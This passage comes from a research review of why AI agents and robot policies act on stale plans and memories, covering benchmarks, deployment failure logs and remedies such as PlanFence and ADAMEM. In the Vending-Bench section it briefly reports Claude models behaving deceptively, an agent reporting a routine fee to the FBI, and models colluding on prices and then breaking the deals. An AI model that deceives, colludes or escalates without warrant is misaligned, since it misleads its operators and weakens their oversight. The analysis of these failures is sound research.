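Images at least doubled the success rate of every model in the table except the weakest. Detailed error messages could partly replace images. When the messages included the reason for each failure, such as that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 23.4% to 41.2%. Qwen3-VL did better with these explanations and no images (38.3%) than with images and messages that reported only the failure. Tests with detailed error messages may therefore overstate how well an agent can notice problems by looking. Kimi-K2.5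 did not benefit from the explanations, perhaps because it already saw most of what they described.

Removing the notes lowered Kimi's success rate from 68.8% to 61.1% but raised GPT-4o's from 23.4% to 29.9%. A weaker model's notes may carry its mistakes from one step to the next, although results also varied between repeated runs.

The weaker models often got stuck repeating an action or attempting impossible ones, while the stronger models usually failed by running out of steps. Some of these failures were mistakes of perception, as when GPT-4o once mistook a reflection for flames and reasoned that a pan was on fire. The success rate does not distinguish such mistakes from cases in which the agent saw the problem but kept to its plan.

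AsgardBench also makes reconsidering easier than it would be in ordinary use, because the model has to write a new plan at every step. Only the agent changes the room, so most surprises contradict an assumption in the plan (for example, that the mug is clean) rather than something the agent saw earlier.

### A memory that contradicts the image

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested agents whose memories were accurate until the environment changed. The agent must cross a frozen lake, an eight-by-eight grid of cells, and the run ends if it steps into a hole. Its memory has one line of text per cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". The software then turns some ice into holes and some holes into ice. The agent sees the whole current grid, as text or as an image.

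Before the agent moved, the researchers asked the model which memories were stale. They scored the answers with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged memories that really are stale, and recall is the share of stale memories that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 9 of the 64 memories are stale and a model flags 12, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.89 and its F1 is 0.76. A model that flags nothing has an F1 of 0, although it is right about 55 of the 64 memories.

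When the grid was given as text, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 all had an average F1 above 0.88. When it was given as an image, Qwen still scored 0.887, but Claude's score fell by 0.13, GPT-4o's fell by 0.60, and GLM's was only 0.067. GLM flagged a "safe" memory in 4.5% of cases where the cell had become a hole and 5.0% of cases where it was still ice, so the image made almost no difference to its answers. It often described the cell as it was recorded in memory, and it reported full confidence every time, so its confidence would not help in finding these errors.

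Sun and Zhang tested whether detecting stale memories led to better action by comparing agents with no memory, all 64 memories, and a filtered memory. To filter the memories, the model judged them in batches of ten, and the software deleted those the model flagged. The table shows the results for text grids where clustered changes made about 14% of the memories stale.

| Model | Memory | Reached the goal | Fell into a hole |
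|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | All | 14.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 32.8% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 53.6% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All | 40.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Filtered | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | None | 80.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | All | 80.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Filtered | 82.0% | 10.0% |

These falls were avoidable, in the sense used for stale actions in the tool tests, because the holes were visible in the current grid. Filtering prevented many of them, especially for GPT-4o, but it made the agents only about as safe as agents with no memory. This is partly because the agents could always see the whole lake, so their memory added no information. A robot can't simply discard its memory of another room, because its current view doesn't show that room.

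The gain also came from deleting the stale text, so the experiment doesn't show that a model that notices a conflict will act well on it with the old memory still in view. Some falls remained even with perfect filtering: when Sun and Zhang replaced GPT-4o's own judgments with the correct labels, its success rate changed by at most two percentage points. GPT-4o evidently had trouble choosing safe moves even with accurate information.

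With images, filtering did not consistently help, as would be expected if the model can't tell which memories are stale. But each result is based on only 30 runs.

### Instructions and failures that arrive during an action

In both of these tests, the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) lets events happen while robots are still moving. An agent directs one to three simulated robots in jobs such as sorting a warehouse, doing laundry or making deliveries, each of which takes 10 to 90 successful actions. The agent receives a structured description of the scene instead of images and calls ready-made skills such as "take" and "put". While a robot is carrying out a skill, it accepts only the command "cancel".

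The benchmark has 1,254 episodes. Some run without disturbances. In others, the user changes a rule or an assignment partway through, a grasp fails, an object goes undetected, or an urgent request such as "Stop X, do Y, and continue X later" interrupts the work.

Even in undisturbed episodes, GPT-6.1 Sol completed only 73.5% of those with one robot and 74.3% of those with two or three. Bernat and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 261,646 example decisions. It completed 67.6% with one robot but only 11.4% with several, so it had not learned to keep track of several jobs at once.

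Agents also often failed to resume interrupted work. In episodes with several robots, GPT-6.1 Sol never wrongly cancelled or reassigned a robot when a new request came in, but it successfully resumed the earlier work in only 12 of 21 cases. The small model wrongly cancelled or reassigned robots in 22 of 27 cases and successfully resumed the work in none of 12 cases. This failure is the opposite of following a stale plan, because the agent drops a commitment to a job that is still wanted.

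Bernat and colleagues also took the tasks each model solved undisturbed and measured what share it still solved when they added a disturbance. The small model kept a larger share than GPT-6.1 Sol, but a weak model can score well on this measure while completing few interrupted tasks. For example, a model that solves 20 of 100 undisturbed tasks and 15 of those after an interruption scores 75%. A model that solves 70 undisturbed and 42 of those after an interruption scores 60%, although it completes almost three times as many interrupted tasks.

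An accurate record of the task seems to help. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 5.7% of undisturbed episodes with the full history and 1.0% with only the last eight messages. Results got worse when a second copy of the model kept a record of goals and progress, because the record was often incomplete and the first copy could not recover the missing information. They improved when the software supplied a correct record.

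Some of the reported failures may not be the agent's fault. In about a fifth of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures on a smaller set of episodes, another language model rejected the agent's written answer to the user, and such judges can be wrong.

### Copying the previous movement

The agents above choose among prebuilt skills, whereas a vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. The trained model, called a policy, usually learns by imitating recordings of people steering a robot through a task. Many of these policies see only the current image, which isn't enough for some tasks. For example, a robot that has to pick up a cube three times sees much the same scene before the second pick as before the third.

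Adding a history solves this but creates a new problem. Suppose the person changes the robot's movement at ten of a recording's 200 steps. A policy that always repeats the previous movement is right at the other 190 steps, or 95% of the time, when researchers test it on the recording. This works because the recording supplies the person's previous movement at every step. On a robot, the previous movement is the policy's own, so the policy begins at rest and never moves.

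Another policy might use the camera and get 175 of the 190 repetitions and nine of the ten changes right. It would score only 92% on the recording, but it might complete the task.

Researchers call this the copycat problem. It is closely related to causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but does not cause it. For instance, if people always pause before opening the gripper, the policy may learn to open it after any pause. Language agents that imitate their own earlier replies have a similar problem.

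*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple task to illustrate the difficulty of learning from long histories. An agent starts at 0 and must reach either −1 or +1, but it sees which one is the goal only once, at a random moment. The policy has to find that moment in its history and ignore the rest. Success fell as the history grew, and adding demonstrations appeared to stop helping before the problem was solved.

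They also found that a long visual history can impair a robot's movements even when the robot remembers correctly. In a simulated task, a robot had to open the drawer where another robot had put a cube. A policy that received selected past images always chose the right drawer. It failed only in its movements, for example by missing the handle, so failing a memory task does not always mean that the robot misremembered.

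### Action chunks

Many robot policies output a chunk, a sequence of several movements that the robot executes before the policy uses a new image. The system in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) uses chunks of 30 movements, which would take 1.5 seconds at 20 movements per second. If somebody moves the target at a random point during the chunk, the robot continues towards the old position for 0.75 seconds on average.

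A chunk is a short commitment, with the same trade-off as a written plan. Suppose a bottle stands between a robot and a cup, and people in the recordings went around it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A policy that chooses afresh at every step may start to the left, switch to the right and hit the bottle. A policy that uses chunks goes far enough in one direction that continuing that way becomes the obvious choice. But if the bottle falls over during a long chunk, the robot takes longer to respond.

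*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier paper on this conflict between consistency and reactivity. In its method, the robot observes the scene again before finishing a chunk of actions and generates several possible new chunks. The method favours those that agree with the previous decision, so the robot can respond to a change without switching direction for no reason.

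A robot can choose consistent movements and still fail to detect whether the last chunk worked. *AGM* (2026) addresses this problem in policies that execute chunks without tracking their progress. In such a system, software may record an attempted step as completed. If the gripper closes on air and the memory says "cube picked up", the false record remains after the failed grasp is over. *AGM* reports that this kind of memory can do worse than having no record of progress.

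AGM keeps a fixed list of subgoals and a pointer to the current one, and moves the pointer only after checking that the robot has physically achieved the subgoal. The robot can therefore continue, try again or stop between chunks of actions. In simulation, AGM succeeded in 100% of runs of a task that requires picking up a cube a given number of times, and in 84% of runs of a bin-filling task. Its average success rate over four counting tasks was 7.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier system with a memory.

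### Robot memory as a clock

A robot may also misjudge its progress even when no action has failed. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied a policy that stores 32 timestamped images, spaced evenly over the time since the task began. They used two simulated tasks from RoboMME, a benchmark for robot memory. In one, the robot picks up a cube and puts it down as many times as instructed, from one to five, and then presses a button. In the other, it swings a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times.

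Zhang and An made the robot stop twice for five seconds, which changed nothing in the scene. They then repeated the pauses but kept the images from the pauses out of the robot's memory and stopped its clock. Each result covers the same 50 episodes.

| Condition | Picking task | Swinging task |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 47 successes | 44 successes |
| Pauses enter the memory | 16 | 10 |
| Pauses hidden from the memory | Within 3 of the first row | Within 3 of the first row |

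Nearly all of the robot's failures after visible pauses came from pressing the button too early. The robot never succeeded when the task required two or more repetitions. Hiding the pauses restored its performance, so the memory caused the failures, not the physical interruption.

The policy had apparently learned to use elapsed time instead of counting. The demonstrations proceeded at a steady pace, so a predictor given only the elapsed time could identify the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy in the picking task and 80% in the swinging task. To test this, Zhang and An left the images unchanged and multiplied their time stamps by 1.5. Successes in the picking task fell from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. When they halved the time stamps, the robot tended to make extra repetitions.

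A policy trained without the time stamps still succeeded in only 21 and 14 of 50 episodes after visible pauses. The pauses still take up space in a memory that samples images evenly over time. If a task has 450 steps of work and the pauses add 200, about ten of the 32 stored images (32 × 200/650) show the robot doing nothing. In another task, longer pauses pushed images of a demonstration out of the memory, and the number of successful episodes fell from 33 to 7.

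Robot memories that recorded completed subgoals were unaffected by pauses or small wrist movements, although they counted less well when there was no disturbance. Of two policies from other developers, one fell from 50 successes to 7 in the picking task when pauses were added, while the other fell only from 50 to 47. The result is strong evidence of a clock in one family of policies, but other policies may not have one.

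Adding pauses to the training data did not help, because the retrained policy became worse at counting. Removing any stretch in which the world returned to an earlier state worked better. This at least doubled the number of successes after disturbances, without retraining. However, it can also remove real work, such as a repetition in which a robot picks up a cube and puts it back in the same place.

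### Summaries, recent images and tracked facts

Two further designs separate what a robot needs to remember briefly from what it needs to remember for the whole task. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) added two memories to π0.6, a vision-language-action model. One holds recent images, covering a few seconds to almost a minute. The other is a written summary of what the robot has done, such as "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter", which the model updates as it works.

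The tests used real robots in tasks of up to 15 minutes. In one task, a robot gathered the ingredients and cookware for a recipe from cupboards, drawers and the fridge. In another, it cleaned a kitchen, including washing dishes and wiping surfaces. The robot did better with both recent images and a summary in memory than with either one alone or with neither. Without the images, it could go on wiping the same surface indefinitely, and without the summary, it lost track of completed steps and open doors.

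Shorter tasks show more precisely what the memories add. In one, a person put an object into one of four drawers and the robot had to find it. The model without memory opened the right drawer 25% of the time, no better than chance. It also did no better than chance (50%) at deciding whether to add another scoop of coffee. With recent images in memory, the robot performed both tasks reliably.

Torne and colleagues also tried replacing the summary with a complete list of the robot's past subtasks, which worked much worse. In the demonstrations, a person usually picks up a bowl once. A robot may need three attempts, so its list contains "pick up bowl" three times, which is unlike anything in its training. The summary, by contrast, does not change until the bowl is in the gripper.

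But a robot also needs to remember a failed attempt long enough to try something else. Torne and colleagues trained the model on cases where a person corrected a failure, with the failure still in the model's recent images. The robot learned to change its grip after failing to pick up chopsticks, and to pull a fridge door from the other side after failing to open it. A failure can therefore be useful in a memory that lasts for seconds, although it can be harmful in one that lasts for minutes.

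*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleARM, a system that stores particular facts instead of images or a general summary. It uses the instruction to select which facts to track, such as the number of repetitions, which container hides a cube, or the order of a route. Vision software updates each fact only when it has enough evidence. The robot receives a stored fact only when the next subtask depends on it. Before the robot acts, the system finds the relevant object again in the current image, so a stored fact that a cube is under the red cup does not send the robot to the cup's old position.

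The table compares three approaches on all 16 RoboMME tasks: SimpleARM, a policy without memory, and the even sampling of images that Zhang and An studied.

| Kind of task | No memory | Sampled images | SimpleARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and timing | 38.0% | 65.2% | 57.0% |
| Keeping track of hidden objects | 39.3% | 25.1% | 78.7% |
| Identifying objects from earlier | 31.6% | 36.3% | 78.5% |
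| Imitating a demonstration | 21.9% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| All tasks | 32.7% | 44.5% | 67.2% |

The systems differ in more than their memory, but removing individual parts of SimpleARM shows that the stored facts matter. Taking out the counter lowered success in the swinging task by 62 percentage points. The count also had to be accurate, since the robot succeeded in 82 of the 88 runs with an exact count and in none of the 17 with a count that was too low.

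SimpleARM did worse than sampled images in the first row mainly because it could not do one task that depends on precise timing. Sampled images also had a higher success rate in the swinging task, 92.0% compared with 76.7%. Zhang and An's results suggest that this lead may partly reflect the task's steady pace and might disappear if the robot had to wait. SimpleARM was not tested with pauses.

### From simulators to real robots

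Each simulator leaves out part of the problem. AsgardBench places the agent in front of any object it selects and picks a cupboard with enough space. MAGMA-Bench replaces vision with a description of the scene. In the frozen lake simulator, the whole lake is always visible. None of them tests whether a robot whose arm is moving would notice an unannounced change at the edge of its camera's view in time to stop.

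Mistakes in these tests also have unrealistic consequences. In AsgardBench, an impossible action only uses up a step, so trying it to see what happens is often reasonable. On the lake, one wrong step ends the run. Real mistakes fall between these extremes. A robot may spill half the coffee or push a plate out of reach, and then have to continue from there.

Remedies can depend on information that only a simulator provides. Zhang and An's software recognises an uneventful period partly from exact readings of the force on the arm and the robot's outline. They present it as a test of their explanation, not as a system ready for use. They also scripted every pause, so their results do not show how often a real robot would wait long enough to lose count.

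Some simulation results carry over to hardware. AGM succeeded in 100% and 82% of runs on a physical robot, close to its 100% and 84% in simulation. The evidence is much weaker for the written memory that Xu, Li and Ye tested. In a simulated package-sorting task, the memory raised the average share of completed stages from 41.7% to 63.9%. On a real robot that had to put a block on a plate, the average rose from 62.5% to 66.3%. Three of the four stages each improved from 50% to 55%, which is one extra success in 20 trials. The real task was also short, so the robot had little to remember.

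Even the long kitchen tasks in *MEM* mainly test whether a robot remembers what it has done, not whether it notices that someone has undone it. For example, a robot may correctly write in its summary that it has put three bowls in the cabinet. If a person then takes one out and closes the door, the summary is stale, and the robot has no reason to open the cabinet again.

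## Failure logs and reports from agents in use

Failure logs and reports from ordinary use show which problems arise outside experiments, but they give less evidence about the causes. An experimenter who renames a tool or moves a mug knows exactly when the agent's plan went out of date. In ordinary use, researchers and users have to work this out from the agent's logs after a failure.

### Failures labelled by hand

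In *OdysseyArena*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built four simulated environments with hidden rules. In one, the agent has to switch on a set of lights, each of which responds only if certain other lights are on or off. In another, it has to install compatible versions of software packages. The other two involve trading shares and running a power grid. The researchers read 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and labelled what had gone wrong. A run could have several labels.

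| Label | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exploration | Settles on a poor strategy without testing others | 38 |
| Memory problems | Finds the relevant facts but fails to use them later | 27 |
| Stagnation | Repeats invalid actions despite clear negative feedback | 13 |
| Poor planning | Cannot form a high-level plan | 2 |

The researchers labelled only failed runs, so these counts don't give rates among all runs. In the three environments where a run can fail, Gemini's success rates imply about 192 failures in 360 runs, so the 47 labelled failures cover at most a quarter of them. If repeated invalid actions had also appeared in, say, 10 of 40 successful runs, the rate would be 25% among successes and 28% among failures, and repetition would hardly explain why runs fail. Labelling also requires judgement, and Oota and colleagues' two judges often disagreed about the same run.

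Xu and colleagues calculated, across all runs, the share of actions in which an agent immediately repeated an action in the same state without making progress. Models that did this more often had lower success rates. In the lights task such repetition is a mistake, because the rules are fixed and a switch that has just failed will fail again. But the comparison between models doesn't show that repetition caused the failures, since a weak model may repeat itself and also fail for other reasons.

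None of the labels corresponds to a stale plan. An agent that sticks to a bad strategy is counted under "limited exploration", and its strategy may rest on a belief that was never true. For example, light 3 may need light 2 on and light 1 off, but an agent that happens to switch on light 3 right after light 2 may conclude that only light 2 matters. When the researchers told Gemini the rules, its success rose from 44% to 100% in the lights task and from 66% to 97% in the package task, so most of its failures there came from not discovering the rules. The "poor planning" label concerns forming a plan rather than revising one, so its low count does not show that Gemini revises its plans well.

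The memory label is also uncertain, because some of what looks like forgetting may come from the software. In the lights and package tasks, the software gave the model every past action and result, so compaction could not have removed them. But the software left out the model's earlier reasoning, so an agent that worked out at step 30 that two packages conflict had to work it out again at step 31. In the power-grid task, wind and solar output followed cycles of 15 to 25 days, but the agent saw only the last 40 days, so it could never see three full cycles at once.

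The researchers also varied how much history the agent received in the package task. Gemini succeeded in 70.8% of runs with 50 turns of history, 76.7% with 100, 70.0% with 150 and 65.8% with 200. They conclude that agents cannot reason well over very long histories, which fits the controlled experiments. But the task ends after 120 steps. If a turn is one step, the agent received the full history at both 150 and 200 turns, so the four-point difference between them is chance, and part of the gain at 100 turns may be too.

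Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, inspected failures of agents doing household tasks in simulated apartments. They describe three types without giving counts:

- The agent goes to a plausible but wrong place, such as a sofa instead of a bed when the user is tired.
- It circles between two or three rooms until it runs out of steps.
- It completes the early parts of a long task, then fails at the later ones and often returns to things it has already done.

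They call the third type "context saturation collapse" and attribute it to text dropping out of a full context window, but their own figures make this doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which completed only 20% of the long tasks, used about 245,000 tokens over 52 steps, or less than 5,000 per step. That is a tiny fraction of what such a model can read at once. The software passed on only the last ten actions and a summary that the model rewrote at each step. More likely, finished work dropped off the list of actions and the summary left it out.

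A test with GPT-5.2 on a small set of tasks supports this. Without the summary, the success rate fell from 74% to 38%, and the agent kept returning to finished work. When a plain list of past actions replaced the summary, the success rate was 62%.

### Three causes of the same behaviour

These cases show that an agent can appear to keep using old information for different reasons. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to save results in a text file, and the agent writes a plan. At step 20 the user asks for a database instead, but at step 60 the agent writes to the text file. The cause could be the model, the software around it or compaction, and the text the model received at step 60 would be different in each case.

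| Cause | What the model received at step 60 |
|---|---|
| The model held to the old plan | The request for a database, and the plan only where the agent first wrote it |
| The software supplied the old plan | A fresh copy of the plan, from a file or to-do list that the software adds |
| Compaction removed the correction | The old plan or a summary of it, without the request for a database |

An investigator can distinguish these causes only if the log contains the exact text sent to the model at each step. The conversation on a user's screen is not enough, because it may show messages that the software has dropped from that text and omit files that the software has added to it.

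When several causes combine, even a complete log may not show how much each contributed to a mistake. For example, a log can show that the software gave the model a fresh copy of the plan and that the model also had the request for a database, which corrected the plan, but not whether the model would have made the same mistake without the copy. Finding out requires running the step again with the copy removed, as in the experiments that edit an agent's history.

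Sometimes the software also carries out the plan. In *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents play a survival game in which remembered information can go out of date. An agent can write programs that control its character between calls to the model. If such a program keeps gathering wood while the character starves, the software is executing a stale plan that the model wrote earlier, without the model deciding to continue. The benchmark scores the model and its software as one system, so the scores alone cannot show which one caused a failure.

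### Gemini 2.5 and Pokémon

In one of the best-known cases, from 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue on a live stream. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes two runs. The first took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the software. The second took 406.5 hours, with a slightly newer version of the model and software that stayed the same throughout.

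Every 100 turns, the software replaced the recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same text and criticised the agent's play.

In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the player must instead bring him an item called Tea, which does not exist in the original. Gemini was playing the original, but it decided several times that it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it. This belief probably came from training data about the remake. It was not a stale fact, because it had never been true in the game Gemini was playing.

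*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for cases in which false information gets into the agent's goals and summaries, which can take a very long time to correct. In one case, the agent walked in and out of a house to try to get a guard to move. A second instance of Gemini, meant to catch such mistakes, sometimes caused them.

In these cases the model wrote the false goal and the software gave it back at every turn, so both contributed. The full log would show when the goal first appeared. Someone would have to delete the goal and rerun the game from that point to find out whether Gemini would have gone back to the Tea without the goal. Compaction may also have contributed, if a summary kept "find the Tea" and dropped the evidence against it. Checking this requires comparing each summary with the 100 turns it replaced, and Google's account does not include that comparison.

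For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it were new to the game. It then avoided several of the earlier mistakes, which suggests that knowledge from training had caused some of them. The shorter playing time is weaker evidence, because the model and the software had also changed.

According to the report, the agent also tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans when its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal. It agrees with Wan and colleagues' controlled experiments, but there is no comparison with a shorter history at the same point in the game.

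The agent was sometimes right to persist with a goal for a long time. After losing to an opponent who used Water-type Pokémon, it spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon suited to beating her, then won the rematch. Someone who counted only the hours spent on one goal would have flagged both this training and the search for the Tea.

### Orders that had not arrived

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders goods by email and tells a second agent to restock the machine. The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes. Each model had five runs.

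Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played once, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Many failures began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. They came later that day, so the attempt to restock failed. The agent then looked for some other explanation instead of waiting or checking again.

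In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, the model reported the charge to the FBI as a crime. It answered later reminders by insisting that the business was dead. The original mistake resembles the belief inertia that Wang and colleagues measured.

In one run, an agent using Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on a fact that had gone stale. It checked its stock once, before the delivery, and correctly found that the goods were missing. After they arrived, it kept emailing the supplier every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The software sends an email when goods arrive and announces new email each morning, so the change was not silent.

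The three causes are easier to separate here than in the Pokémon runs. The software did not add an old plan to the agent's history. Compaction probably doesn't explain the first demands, because Haiku took an average of 32 simulated days to fill its 30,000 tokens, so the notice of new email should have stayed in view for weeks. The agent therefore seems to have ignored the notice or never opened the email. By the later demands, the software may have deleted the notice, and the agent's own complaints were filling the history. This could be checked by counting tokens in the log, since the cutoff is a fixed number of tokens.

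Backlund and Petersson argue that a full memory does not explain the failures. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day a model stopped selling and the average day its memory filled up. The correlation rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days but took 111 to fill its memory.

The higher figure does not show that a full memory causes failure either, because a model that writes more each day both fills its memory and reaches its 2,000-message limit in fewer days. Averages also don't show the order of events within a run. Cases like Haiku's are better evidence, because it stopped selling after eight days on average, well before its memory was full.

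Reports on later models mostly cover other faults. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor to Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems. The new benchmark also draws on experience with real vending machines, seven of which were operating by the time of Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive behaviour in several Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.

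When three models competed in a vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Undercutting competitors can be profitable, so the broken agreement is not evidence that the agent lost track of its plan.

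Later models evidently keep a business going for longer, but they may still act on stale facts, because an agent can make a profit despite many such mistakes. *MerchantBench*, a test in which agents run an online shop, defines long-term coherence as keeping a purpose while adapting decisions to the evidence. A final balance does not measure these two abilities separately.

### A coding agent that returned to finished plans

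A 2026 thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes something closer to a stale plan. In *Agent stuck referencing stale, completed plans*, a user reported that the agent went back to completed plans in nearly every long session, after four or five rounds of work on substantial features. It presented an old plan when the user asked for a new one, and when asked to change the code, it ignored the request and ran the previous plan's checks. The user was running GPT-5.5 with a context window of a million tokens.

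A Cursor staff member replied that the behaviour looked familiar and blamed compaction, in which the software summarises a session. The summary compresses the plan and to-do list, and can keep strong signals that an old task still needs doing. The staff member suggested starting a new session for each big feature or telling the agent to ignore earlier plans.

This explanation is plausible, since Cursor's developers know how their software builds its summaries and had already fixed related bugs. But it was a first diagnosis, and the staff member asked for an identifier so that engineers could find the session in their logs. The user first noticed the problem when the context held between 100,000 and 400,000 tokens, far below the limit of a million. If the software had not yet summarised anything by then, compaction could not have caused the problem. The user suspected instead that the software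 had wrongly recorded the old plan as unfinished. To test these explanations, engineers could check in the logs whether the first summary came before the first mistake, and whether the model had received the latest request and a correct record of the finished plan.

A second user in the thread had a different problem. The user typed only "continue" in an unrelated conversation, and the agent asked whether to continue a plan from a file that had been open in the editor, even though the user had set a rule forbidding it to mention such files. The staff explained that Cursor sends the model open and recently viewed files, along with the active plan, and that a user's rules do not remove this material. The software supplied the old plan, and the agent did not commit to it, since it asked before doing anything.

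Two users each reported a different problem in the thread, so it cannot show how common either problem is. Cursor's staff later closed the thread, saying they had made several improvements to how the agent handles plans and summaries, and invited the first user to open a new one if the problem continued.

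## Trials of remedies

Cursor's staff advise starting a new session for each big feature, which discards a stale plan along with everything else the agent has learned in the session. Researchers have tested more selective remedies. Some are simple, such as telling the agent to read the documentation or read back a stored result, adding truthful notes about past errors, or training a model to choose when to plan. Others add software that checks the plan, prompts the agent to reconsider it, or limits how easily the agent can switch plans. The people who designed these larger systems also ran the trials and chose the tasks and comparisons, so independent tests would be valuable.

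### Checking a plan's inputs before acting

In the earlier shipping example, an agent has read a customer's cancellation but still follows a plan that predates it. PlanFence, a system by Chen and colleagues, catches this by recording what each plan was based on:

1. When an agent stores a plan, the software attaches the identifiers of the exact records that the planner received, such as version 3 of the requirement.
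2. Before an action that affects the outside world, the software follows these links back from the plan and finds the version of each input that the plan used, F.
3. It notes the version that the acting agent now holds, C, and asks whichever agent owns the record for the current version, H.
4. It allows the action only if F = C = H for every input that the developer has declared relevant.
5. Otherwise it fetches any missing update and lets the agent write one new plan, which has to pass the same check. If the versions still differ or a record is missing, it blocks the action.

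In the shipping example, F is version 3, while C and H are version 4. A check that compared only C with H would let the order go out.

Chen and colleagues first tested S-Bus, an existing checker that logs what an agent reads during its session. S-Bus caught all 30 changed requirements when the same agent planned and acted. It caught none when one agent inherited another's plan, because the second agent had read only the new requirement. S-Bus caught all 30 once the researchers gave it the requirement versions on which the inherited plan was based, which showed that it had failed for lack of that evidence. PlanFence recovers those versions itself and caught 29, with one trial timing out at the start.

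In 30 live runs, five agents using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B worked together on reservations, orders and software deployments, and a requirement changed after they had planned. All 30 tasks succeeded with PlanFence, and all 30 failed when the software only refreshed the acting agent's memory.

That comparison puts the refresh at a disadvantage, because it came after the agent had chosen its action. In a later control, the agent received the new requirement first, and its action was right in 28 of 30 runs. All the tasks still failed, because another agent, which audited the result, had the old requirement and made a wrong correction. PlanFence passes the checked requirement to the auditor. Chen and colleagues did not test giving every agent the new requirement before it acts, which might have worked about as well as PlanFence.

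An earlier set of 30 runs without any check suggests that fresh memory is often not enough. In 25 of them, the acting agent had the new requirement but an outdated plan, and it took the wrong action in 15 of those and the right one in 10.

In replays over simulated mobile connections, PlanFence delayed each action by 0.14–0.24 seconds, compared with about 0.6 seconds for a model call. Announcing every change to all agents was quicker when changes were rare, but took 1.2 seconds at around 16 changes per action. PlanFence can also stop work entirely if the inputs keep changing. With a two-second planning delay and two relevant changes per second, it blocked all 30 attempts.

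PlanFence checks only the inputs that the developer declares relevant. An input can also change between the check and the action, which happened in one live run. More fundamentally, the method needs a source that holds the current version, such as a database that records order cancellations, and no official record exists for things like the location of a mug.

### Letting the model decide when to refresh

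Without such a source, the agent has to judge from its own observations whether its plan is still good. *ADAMEM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model do this at every step. The agent keeps a short written strategy based on similar tasks it has completed. It proposes an action and says whether the strategy needs refreshing. The prompt suggests a refresh if an observation contradicts the strategy, similar actions keep failing, or the agent faces an unfamiliar obstacle. If the model says yes, the software discards the proposed action and retrieves the most similar moment from past successful runs. The model then writes a new strategy and chooses again.

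The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms.

| Guidance from past runs | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 77,000 |
| A stored strategy, retrieved once at the start | 49.3% | 81,000 |
| A full past run, retrieved once at the start | 52.1% | 117,000 |
| A strategy that lasts until the model asks for a refresh | 54.0% | 90,000 |
| A new strategy on request, for one step only | 54.5% | 150,000 |

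The refreshed strategy's lead over the full past run is within the variation between repeated runs, though it grew to six points in unfamiliar rooms. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of refreshing, because no agent wrote a strategy for its own situation once and then kept it.

The model triggered a refresh at only 12% of steps. When the researchers forced one at every step, success rose to 65.5%, so the model had probably skipped many useful refreshes. But this used nearly three times as many tokens per step as running without memory. The gain also depended on basing each new plan on relevant past runs. When the agent had to write a new strategy at every step without them, it solved only 34.8% of tasks, fewer than with no strategy at all.

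An agent that decides for itself when to refresh its strategy can fail to do so because it is still committed to the old one. In one run, the agent searched 17 cabinets and seven drawers for a butter knife without success. It reasoned that its search was merely incomplete, declined to refresh the strategy and ran out of steps. Zhang and colleagues call this "strategy inertia". They tested only models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, so a stronger model might be better at judging when to refresh.

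### A staleness score

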